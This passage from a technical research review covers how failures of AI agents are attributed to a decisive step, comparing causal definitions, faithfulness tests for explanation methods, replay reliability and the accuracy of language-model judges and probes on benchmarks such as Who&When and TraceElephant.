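Triantafyllou and colleagues searched exhaustively through combinations of at most four changed actions. Even with that limit, a 50-step run with one alternative action at each step has about 250,000 combinations to check.

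*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaced this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It builds combinations of changed actions one at a time and mostly explores the branches that look promising after trial simulations. The definition and the responsibility formula allow it to discard many branches. For example, once a set of changes prevents the failure, adding more changes to it cannot produce a smallest set. In three card games, the method almost always approximated the exact degrees of responsibility better than random or exhaustive search did with the same amount of computation.

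Faster search doesn't remove uncertainty about the noise. To handle it, Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw many possible noise values that fit the observed run, calculate the degrees for each, and average them. If the run reveals little about the noise, this average can be far from the true answer even with unlimited computation. The calculation also depends on the untestable assumption behind the Gumbel-max model.

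### Two meanings of the decisive step

Benchmarks for failures of language-model agents usually involve identifying one decisive step, but they define it differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduce the Who&When benchmark, where the decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, where the decisive step is the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails.

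Who&When's and TraceElephant's definitions select different steps in the original refund run. If the agent had looked up the rules and then acted correctly, the run would have succeeded, so Who&When's definition selects the skipped look-up. TraceElephant's selects the approval, because an agent that has skipped the look-up may still refuse the refund, and failure becomes inevitable only once it approves. For a fixed policy, TraceElephant's definition therefore selects the same step as Shah's point of commitment would with unlimited reruns.

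Who&When's definition also has two readings. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this favours the first mistake, even a harmless one, as long as the task could still succeed at that point. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same benchmark but let the rest of the run "unfold accordingly", which suggests the agents continue as they normally would. The table compares all three rules. In the second row, a reviewer could have stopped the payment but let it through.

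| Run | Correct a mistake and everything after it | Correct a mistake and let the agents carry on | Failure becomes inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund run | Skipped look-up | Skipped look-up or approval, depending on luck | Approval |
| Refund run with a reviewer | Skipped look-up | Skipped look-up or approval, depending on luck | Review |
| Double approval, one after the other | First approval | None | First approval |
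| Nightly script | Approval | None | The first step, whatever it is |

In the double approval, the rules in the outer columns assign blame to whichever agent acted first, although both made the same mistake. The rule in the middle column has the same weakness as the but-for test and identifies no decisive step. In the nightly-script run, the script makes failure inevitable before the agent acts, so the agent's first step would count as decisive even if it were only a greeting. None of the three rules can represent a shared cause, although the Halpern–Pearl definition and NESS both can.

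The reviewer's row reflects a deliberate choice by Chen and colleagues. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice. They attribute the failure to the verifier because its job was to catch such errors and the run could still have been saved. A company can then see where its last safeguard failed, but it may miss the agent that keeps inventing facts. The attribution is also fragile, because a safeguard that works once in a thousand cases is enough to move the decisive step later.

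Researchers don't always distinguish the two meanings. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe their target as the point where a run becomes "irreversibly misdirected", but they define it as the earliest step where correcting a single action would reverse the failure. Labels can also depart from the formal definition, because the experts who labelled Who&When had to weigh several mistakes and choose the most severe, which isn't necessarily the earliest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective, and the three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

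### Failures by omission

Singling out one step as decisive is hardest to justify when an agent fails by not doing something. Suppose an agent has 30 steps for a task that needs at least five useful ones, and it repeats the same fruitless search until it runs out. Failure becomes inevitable after the 26th search, when only four steps remain. But that search is no different from the 25 before it, and a useful action in place of any of them could have led to success. Choosing the earliest of these steps would make the first search the cause, though it may have been reasonable at the time.

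Liao and colleagues treat such loops separately from errors that spread from step to step. They look for the earliest step that starts or sustains the repetition, and also consider actions the agent omitted and its failure to adapt after repeated attempts. If several corrections seem able to rescue the run, they break the tie with fixed rules about responsibility, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. These rules, though possibly sensible, are conventions about who should have acted.

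The law needs such conventions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Spanish Armada was also defeated because no Martian spaceships came to its aid. To avoid absurd results like this, courts usually hold people liable for an omission only if they had a duty to act. The verifier in TraceElephant has such a duty, and so does a refund agent if its instructions require it to look up the rules. If the refund agent could have looked them up at any of ten steps before paying the refund, the duty establishes that the agent was at fault but not which step was the cause.

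Omissions can also overlap. Suppose one agent fails to send a warning, and the reviewer who should have received it has stopped reading warnings. Correcting either omission alone would not have helped. Courts mostly impose no liability in such cases, even though they hold both parties liable when their fires merge. A related rule in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, recognises competing sufficient causes only if both are active forces. Wright criticises this rule with the example of a chain made to hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until it can hold only 150, and Carol loads the chain with 220, so it breaks at the rusty link. Because the rust is a passive condition, the rule implies that neither of them contributed, which Wright considers plainly wrong.

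Wright's later article, *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, explains that an omission usually contributes to harm because something is missing and a process that would have prevented the harm therefore fails. This suggests a better label for such failures in agents, one that names the preventive process, the component that was supposed to carry it out, and the steps during which it could still have worked. For the looping agent, those are steps 1 to 26.

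## What makes an attribution faithful, and how that is tested

A method can pick the wrong step even after an engineer has chosen a definition of a cause. An attribution is faithful if it matches what produced the outcome. It can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, or useful, meaning that it helps someone improve or attack the agent, without being faithful.

Cheng and colleagues measured plausibility by asking 41 people which explanation of an agent's play best matched their intuition. The participants watched videos of a simulated penalty shoot-out in which StateMask and three rival methods had marked the critical steps. StateMask won 71% of the votes when the agent played almost perfectly and 59% when it played less well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method helps people understand the agent, but the participants could check the explanations only against their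 own intuition. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that user studies alone may measure only how convincing an explanation looks.

### Faithful to what?

An attribution can be faithful to a predictor, to the agent's policy or to the process that produced the outcome, and these can come apart. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a common measure for predictors, called infidelity. It treats the attribution φ as a forecast of how much the predictor's output s will change when someone alters the input x by an amount I:

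infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ · I is the change the attribution implies, and the square brackets contain the change that actually occurs, so a perfect attribution scores zero.

Suppose a predictor of the refund agent's failures relies entirely on the confirmation. An attribution that gives the confirmation 1 and every other step 0 then has an infidelity of zero. An attribution that gives the approval 1 scores badly, although the approval led to the payment and the confirmation led to nothing. These scores are correct because infidelity measures how well an attribution matches the predictor, which uses only the confirmation, rather than what happened in the run.

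An attribution can also be faithful to the policy but not to the run. Skipping the rules doubles the refund agent's chance of approving, so attributing an approval to the skip reflects how the policy works. But if the agent would have approved this refund anyway with the same random number U₂, the skip made no difference in this run.

Records alone can't establish whether an attribution is faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) discusses models that control robots and write out their reasoning before they act. It uses interventions to define "mechanistic faithfulness", which requires each stage of the reasoning to depend on the stage before it, and on earlier stages only through that one. As a substitute, the paper checks whether the stages agree in meaning, which it stresses is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a robot might write that it will pick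 up a cup and then pick it up because of what its camera shows, regardless of what it wrote.

### Disturbing the steps ranked highest

Guo and colleagues devised a test for EDGE that later work on game-playing agents has adopted. They take the K steps that a method ranks highest in a recorded game and find the longest unbroken stretch among them. They replay the game up to that stretch, make the agent act at random throughout it, and let the agent finish normally. If the stretch covers l of the game's T steps, and the final reward changes by d out of a possible d_max, then

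fidelity score = log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

A low score is good, because it means a short disturbance had a large effect. For example, if random play during 5% of the game changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.1), or about −2.3. Cheng and colleagues use the same formula with the sign reversed.

EDGE scored best in all three games of its main evaluation, and StateMask later scored best in all ten of its own, ahead of EDGE. But the size of such a lead depends on how the test is set up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one simulated robot tries to run past another, Cheng and colleagues disturbed the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The runner's win rate fell by 36 percentage points with StateMask's choices, and by 15 points with a method that picks the states with the highest value. When they disturbed 30% of steps, it fell by 62 points with either method.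 Disturbing the steps EDGE chose lowered the runner's win rate by 35 points in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, but by only 3 to 12 points in those of Cheng and colleagues, who chose the number of disturbed steps differently.

The test is also limited because it covers only the longest unbroken stretch of a method's top steps. If those steps are scattered through the game, that stretch may be a single step, and the test ignores the others. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the test should cover several stretches.

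Chance can also distort the test, at least for agents whose reruns vary. On the refund run, replacing the irrelevant greeting with a random action would remove the failure 55% of the time, while doing the same at the approval would remove it only 50% of the time. The test would therefore slightly favour a method that attributed the failure to the greeting, unless the tester compared each disturbed replay with one that kept the original action.

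The most serious objection is that the test is circular. It disturbs the agent with the same random actions that StateMask uses in training, so a good score mostly confirms that the training worked.

Huber and colleagues provide evidence of how much it can matter when a test resembles the method it evaluates. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced an agent's choice. The methods they compared cover or blur parts of the screen and record how the agent's output changes. To avoid testing the maps in the same way, they started with a fully obscured screen and uncovered it bit by bit, beginning with the pixels the map ranked highest. The faster the agent's output recovered, the higher the map scored.

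How well the method matched the test still determined the result. One method covers small patches of the screen with a single colour. The table gives its average scores when the output is the agent's estimate of its future reward.

| Game | How the map was made | Score when the test obscures with black | Score when it obscures with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
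| Pac-Man | Grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Pac-Man | At random | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Black patches | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Frostbite | Grey patches | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Frostbite | At random | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Maps made with black patches did very well when the test used black, and worse than a random map when it used noise. Maps made with grey patches showed the opposite pattern, presumably because grey is the average of the noise. Neither pattern held in Breakout. Huber and colleagues infer that each map measures something narrower than people assume. Pac-Man's background is black, so covering an object with black effectively deletes it, and the map shows which objects' presence mattered. Similarly, StateMask shows where random play would worsen the outcome. An engineer who wants to know where a particular safeguard would help needs a test that applies that safeguard.

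### Scrambling the model

If an explanation reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. A standard test therefore replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and produces a new explanation after each layer. Huber and colleagues applied this test to five kinds of saliency map, using 1,000 screens from each of four Atari games.

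Most of the maps changed a great deal, but those from Noise Sensitivity, a popular method designed for game-playing agents, barely changed when Huber and colleagues scrambled the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the agent's choice. Noise Sensitivity blurs part of the screen and adds up the changes in the values of all possible actions. When they measured only the change in the value of the action they wanted to explain, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, so the problem was adding up the changes across all actions.

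Comparing maps can give misleading results. A method called LIME divides the screen into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the same score. Its maps hardly changed according to a similarity measure that is sensitive to edges, probably because the blocks stay in the same place whatever the network does. Two other measures showed clear changes.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on every parameter and still highlight the wrong pixels. Huber and colleagues use the test only to rule out methods that fail it.

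A similar test for attributions of a run's outcome is to change the policy but keep the record. A second refund agent might approve 60% of requests whether or not it has looked up the rules. It can produce the same record as the original agent, including the skipped look-up. Skipping the look-up raised the original agent's chance of failure but made no difference to the second agent's. A method that receives only the record can't distinguish the two agents, so it can't be reliably right about both, although rerunning them would quickly reveal the difference.

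### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argued that many explanations based on saliency maps could not be proved wrong. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used such maps as evidence about agents. Further experiments supported only three of them. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute this.

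Their remedy was to state what the agent had supposedly learned and how this affected its behaviour, then alter the game and check whether the map changed as expected. They tested three of their own hypotheses this way.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents are known for opening a tunnel through the wall. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested the agent was aiming at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and mirrored it, with and without the ball and paddle. The highlight's strength varied with the tunnel's position, so the tunnel alone didn't explain it.

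In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent in the saliency map as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent was using the score to keep track of its route. To test this, Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent scored lower in every case, by varying amounts, but the saliency maps stayed nearly the same. The displayed score evidently affected the agent's play, but the maps gave almost no indication of how much.

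The last hypothesis was that enemies attracted more attention when they came close. But 1,000 frames of ordinary play showed no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its prominence in the map, and moving the enemies had no clear effect either.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. Huber and colleagues object that testing an explanation by altering the game takes a lot of human effort, and that a failed prediction may mean either that the map is wrong or that the person interpreting it misread it. Altering the game can also change more than the researcher intended, as Atrey and colleagues themselves note.

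The practice seems to have improved only slowly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of saliency maps on deep reinforcement learning agents as mainly exploratory, and proposes tracking the maps quantitatively during training. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) finds that research on explanation still lacks objective ways to check explanations against a system's actual mechanism.

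*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates the predictions. An evaluator uses the explanation to predict what the model will do in edited situations. The score is the share of predictions that are correct, not the share of the explanation that is true. Because the tests come from the explanation, an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. The paper therefore recommends also checking how much information each explanation contains.

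Predictions of this kind test general claims better than claims about a single run. Suppose someone blames the skipped look-up for the refund, and making look-ups compulsory then reduces the failure rate from 45% to 30%. The general claim that skipping look-ups causes failures has passed a serious test, but in the original run the agent might have approved the refund even after reading the rules.

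### Planting a cause

Another way to test an attribution method is to use a case where the right answer is already known. With image classifiers, researchers can add an artificial feature to the pictures, train a model that has to rely on it, and check whether a saliency map highlights it. Huber and colleagues explain that this is difficult with game-playing agents because there is no ready-made set of pictures to alter, and it isn't clear how an agent's long-term plans should respond to an artificial feature. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* instead proposes testing methods on the games console itself, which is complex but whose workings are completely known.

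Benchmarks for language-model agents can test an attribution method by inserting an error into a run and checking whether the method finds it. But the inserted error may not have caused the failure that follows. Suppose an engineer forces the refund agent to skip the rules and collects the runs that end in a refund. If the same random number U₂ decides the approval with or without the skip, half of these runs would have ended in a refund anyway, so it is wrong to label the skip as their cause. Labeling a run correctly requires comparing versions with and without the error, using the same random draws in both.

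### Limits that no method of a given kind can escape

Some attribution failures do not depend on how well a method works. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for any attribution that is complete and linear. An attribution is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, which is the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values for a model's inputs and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

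The proof relies on the fact that a model's behaviour near an input can vary while the attribution stays the same. Suppose a model's chance of approving a refund depends only on the amount requested. A customer asks for £50, the chance is 0.60, and the average over past requests is 0.45. Completeness requires the amount's contribution to be the difference, 0.15. But this doesn't show whether asking for £45 would have raised the chance. The chance might rise or fall around £50, and changing the model's output at amounts far from £50 can cancel any effect on the average.

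The theorem has two premises. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of models must be flexible enough to bend in one place without bending in another, as neural networks are. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the actual input. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of not reporting it when the first is present, each for the least favourable model. Then

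specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no use of the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the actual input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

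These results matter because people draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival measure.

Linear models escape the theorem, and the slope is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The general way out is to query the model directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate L, and the question is whether varying one input over a range δ ever changes the output by at least ε, then n random queries detect the change with probability of at least

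1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. For ten inputs that may vary together, the number rises to about 20,000.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the refund run, because its steps are yes-or-no choices, but the same mistake is possible there. If the real agent is compared with one that always looks up the rules and refuses, the skipped look-up has a Shapley value of zero, even though skipping it doubles the real agent's approval rate. Rerunning the agent is the equivalent of a direct query when the thing being explained is a run.

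*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs vary together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking puts every pair in order. In the refund agent's log, for example, one perfect predictor of failure can rely on the approval and another on the confirmation. A faithful ranking has to put the approval first for one predictor and the confirmation first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The only consistent option is to leave the pair unranked. This limit applies to explanations of predictors, and rerunning the agent avoids it.

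### When a rerun can be trusted

Engineers can check every other kind of attribution against reruns, so it matters whether reruns restore what they are supposed to. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random on either 5% or 20% of calls. A fixed script, rather than a language model, chose the actions and retried each failed call. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. Every restored copy matched its snapshot byte for byte.

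| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, with the position of the random stream also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The program used a stream of pseudo-random numbers to decide which tool calls failed. The stream is completely determined by a starting value, the seed. The snapshot didn't record how much of the stream the live run had already used, so the restored copies all resumed at a different point from the live run. The copies had the same tool failures as each other, but these were often different from the live run's. The copies differed from the live run about as often as runs with unrelated random numbers would have.

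Comparing a copy with a separate run revealed the problem, whether that run was the live one or one rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps from the start. Comparing the copies with one another would have suggested that the method worked perfectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's check on the contents of snapshots caught all 45 small changes they had planted, but such a check can't detect that something is missing from a snapshot. The final grade wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it was always the same: the script retried each call until it succeeded.

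Such an error would ruin an analysis of the refund agent. Suppose an engineer restores the agent to the start, forces it to look up the rules and runs it 100 times with the same seed. Every run receives the same U₂, so either all 100 approve the refund or all 100 refuse it. The engineer would report a seemingly precise failure rate of 0% or 100%, when the true rate is 30%. The runs don't give a valid counterfactual either, because their random draws aren't those of the original run.

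The kind of replay an engineer needs depends on the claim. To support a claim about how often the agent would fail, each rerun must have independent randomness, and restored runs must behave like live ones on average. A claim about what would have happened in a particular run needs an exact replay.

Exact replay may be impossible with a language model that another company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to such a model with the same seed, and none of the four calls they could compare reproduced the original text. On servers they controlled, all 34 calls did. Four calls is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but an engineer using a hosted model still has to measure how often repeated calls match before relying on replay.

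They also found a failure in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, that produced no error message. Restoring its database from copied files had no effect at first because the program kept using a version in memory.

### A standard for claims about an agent's history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard based on reruns. The rerun has to change the history the agent sees only in the respect that the explanation names. A method that estimates the effect without reruns is acceptable if its developers have validated it on cases with rerun evidence and reported its errors.

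The researcher should also publish a "replay certificate", which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run whose history is unedited. Claims about a particular run require exact agreement, while claims about rates require the restored and live runs to match on average, within a margin set in advance.

A researcher can change a history by repairing its errors, attributing the same text to a different source, replacing it with neutral text of the same length, or inserting a controlled error. Each change isolates a different effect. In one experiment, researchers presented a model's false statements, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the statements rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, which the wording alone could not explain.

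Editing an agent's history doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If an engineer removes the payment from the refund agent's record after the money has gone, the record no longer matches the account, and the agent faces a situation it could never have reached by itself. To measure the full effect of the payment, the engineer has to restart the run from before the payment or change both the record and the account.

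Existing work rarely meets this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model agents classify 41 papers on agent failures from summaries. One classifier identified only one paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent from it, and the other identified three. Among the methods that rerun agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported a measured replay certificate of the kind its claims require. Their own experiments don't apply the full standard either. A script made all the decisions in their snapshot test, so it remains unknown how much such replay errors would change a language model's behaviour.

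## How well language models find the step that caused a failure

Reruns take a lot of computation and need an environment that an engineer can restore, so most research on failed language-model agents instead uses a judge, which is a language model that reads the record of a failed run and identifies the step at fault. Researchers score the judge by how often its choice matches the label, which usually comes from human experts.

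### Scores on Who&When

The best-known test is Who&When, the benchmark of 184 failed runs, each labeled with the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 come from a hand-built system of five agents and average about 52 steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as a judge. The judge read the whole record at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the mistake until one step was left. In 2025 the best overall accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. On the long runs, no method named the right step in more than 8.8% of cases.

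Newer models do much better. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them with the full record of each run but without the correct answer to the task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found the labelled step in 46.8% of the short runs and 27.6% of the long ones. By October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported 52.4% on short runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and 39.3% on long runs with Claude Opus 4.8.

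Those last two figures are rough. The percentages Zheng and colleagues report are all consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark. If so, 39.3% is 11 of 28 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. They also give the average length of the long runs as 29 steps instead of 52, so they may have left out some of the longest runs or counted steps differently. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be explained by chance, but the ranking of the leading models is uncertain.

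Judges are still much better at naming the agent that caused a failure than the step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs and the right step in 36%. An agent can act many times in one run, so most of the search may remain after a judge names the right agent.

### Information inside the judge

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. They fed the records to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and saved each model's internal activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on labelled runs to tell the faulty steps from the others. On a new run, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

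The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for all seven models, on both short and long runs. With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short runs, while the model itself was right on 14.3% with the best prompting method. On the long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer internally but fail to output it. That is possible, but the probe may also have done better because it was trained on the benchmark's labels, while the model answered without seeing any. The probe may have learned what a labelled step in Who&When typically looks like, which would raise its score without showing that it can work out what went wrong. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes at two points in every layer of each model. If they chose the best probe by its score on the test runs, the reported figures are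 too high.

They then tried to make the models use this information by finding the parts whose attention most often fell on the labelled step and connecting them to the parts that produce the answer. Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs rose from 14.3% to 30.2%. But they used labelled runs to choose which parts to connect, so this doesn't rule out the second explanation either. A fairer comparison would give the model labelled examples too, either in its instructions or through training.

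### What the labels are worth

The quality of the labels limits how accurately a judge can be scored. One way to check the labels is to see whether experts working independently choose the same step. The usual measures of agreement are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chen and colleagues report agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, before the experts discussed their differences, for TraceElephant, the benchmark of 220 failed runs that also records each agent's input.

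Qi and colleagues built another benchmark, TrajErrBench, from 486 failed runs, each labeled by three annotators. Agreement on which step caused the failure was 0.91 for the 400 customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, and 0.67 for the 86 programming runs, which average 120. Models also did worse on the programming runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labeled step in 52.5% of the customer-service runs and 17.4% of the programming runs.

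Long runs are difficult partly because they contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from older benchmarks and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. Only one error in each run had the official label. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 205, 22 were never repaired but did no harm, and 104 persisted until the end. Some of those 104 probably contributed to the failure too, and a judge that named one that did would be scored as wrong even though it had found a real contributing error.

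The record itself may also be incomplete. Who&When shows what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. By the estimate of Chen and colleagues, this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its runs. They tested the effect on TraceElephant by hiding information from a judge that could search the record:

| What the judge can see | Right agent | Right step |
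|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

An engineer debugging their own system normally has all this information, so a judge could do better for them than the Who&When scores suggest, although 30% is still low.

All three sets of labels are expert judgements. High agreement means that experts read the records in the same way, but they could all be wrong about whether correcting the labelled step would have changed the outcome.

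### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared language model judges with a rule that always picks the last step of a failed run. On three sets of customer-service runs, the rule matched the labeled step in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures. No judge or other method they tried on those sets did as well.

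The rule did well mainly because of a labelling convention, as Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge. Success in these tasks depends on the final contents of a database, so they replayed each failed run and checked after every step whether the correct changes could still produce the required contents. If a step made this impossible, they labelled that step. Most runs had no such step, because the agent stopped, or passed the customer to a human, while the task could still have succeeded. They labelled those runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the end.

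In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66, or 11%, had a decisive step that replay could verify. When they tested fixed-position rules on 38 verified failures, the best rule was right 44% of the time and random guessing 42.5%. (Both figures are high because many of the runs have only a few steps.)

The same convention can make a competent judge score poorly if the judge defines the decisive step differently. One judge, Mistral Small, matched the label in 41% of failures in one set. It matched 85% after Naagarajan and Streif told it that the point where the agent gave up counted as decisive, so most of its errors had come from using a different definition.

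The check assumes that everything after a given step goes perfectly, so it counts a step only if even perfect behaviour afterwards couldn't undo the damage. The 11% therefore leaves out failures whose causes could still have been corrected. In the refund run, the check would select the payment rather than the approval, because the approval leaves the database unchanged and a perfect agent could still withhold the money. Yet redrawing the approval prevents 40% of failures, while redrawing the payment prevents none. The check is good at finding irreversible damage, but it misses decisions that only make the damage likely.

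The share of failures that became unrecoverable at some point varied widely. It was 36% for one agent on airline tasks, 2% for the same agent on retail tasks, and 87% for a different agent on telecom tasks. For a programming agent, it was 8% when the repaired program had to pass its tests and 52% when the reference repair only had to fit the altered code.

Position explains much less on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the short runs, and always naming the last step is right in 12.1% of the long ones. On the long runs, the best judge in the original 2025 experiments was right less than 12.1% of the time. But six of the ten published results that Naagarajan and Streif examined clearly beat the best fixed-position rule, so recent judges must be using something in the record besides position.

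### Errors that researchers insert

Labelling failures by hand is slow: three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 runs in Who&When. Who&When Pro, a larger successor, avoids hand labelling by creating the errors. At one step of a run, its developers add an instruction to the prompt that makes the agent go wrong, then let the run continue normally. The step where they intervened becomes the label. The benchmark has 6,257 runs of this kind from eight text-based systems.

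Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether a judge needs to understand these runs to find the error. Finding a mistake normally means comparing steps. For example, an agent might say it is ready to put a book on a shelf, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scores each step separately, using only weighted word counts, and picks the step with the most suspicious wording. It can't check one step against another.

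Two of the eight systems record the agent's reasoning. Using that text alone, the classifier found the inserted error in 100% of the 311 runs from ALFAgent, which plays household text games, and in 95% of the 3,276 runs from smolagents. GPT-4.1 read complete ALFAgent runs and found the error in 58.8% of them. The classifier's most heavily weighted words included "already", "so" and "now", so a person reading the step would probably notice nothing odd. Perhaps a model writes differently when it is instructed to make a mistake.

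In ALFAgent's runs, an even simpler rule is to pick the last step that contains any reasoning. This finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%), because the resumed steps after the error contain no reasoning.

Xu and Gao tested whether judges find the error by noticing where the reasoning stops. They trained two small models on the ALFAgent labels, twice each, and all four versions scored at least 99.7%. They then had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error, without moving the error. The trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of two untrained judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, fell by 4 and 9. The word-count classifier can't detect where reasoning stops, and its score also fell by 9 points, so the extra text alone explains only a small part of the trained judges' drop. Unlike the untrained judges, the trained ones had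 learned a side effect of how the benchmark's developers inserted errors.

In *RECAST*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a locator on the internal activations of a 27-billion-parameter model. It found 91.4% of the errors in Who&When Pro, but only 45.4% in the short runs of Who&When and 33.3% in the long ones. Some of this gap is expected, because the locator was trained on other runs from Who&When Pro but on none from Who&When. But word counts can find nearly all the errors in part of Who&When Pro, so a score of 91% on that benchmark is weak evidence that a method can diagnose failures.

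Inserted errors also change which method looks best. AFTraj, another benchmark, contains both inserted errors and natural ones. A method reads each run from the start and has to raise an alarm at the step where the first error occurs. Xu and Gao compared six methods on 163 failures. Four of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | All failures | 55 natural errors | 108 inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
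| Linear probe on Qwen3-8B | 62% | 31% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61% | 55% | 64% |
| Word counts, one step at a time | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 55% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 and the word counts tie only because of the test's mix of inserted and natural errors. The probe comes first overall, but it would fall behind DeepSeek if inserted errors made up less than 63% of the test; the actual share is 66%. The probe is the same general kind that Zheng and colleagues used. On natural errors it did much worse than either model that answered in words, which is another reason to doubt that a probe's score measures the information a model holds about the failure.

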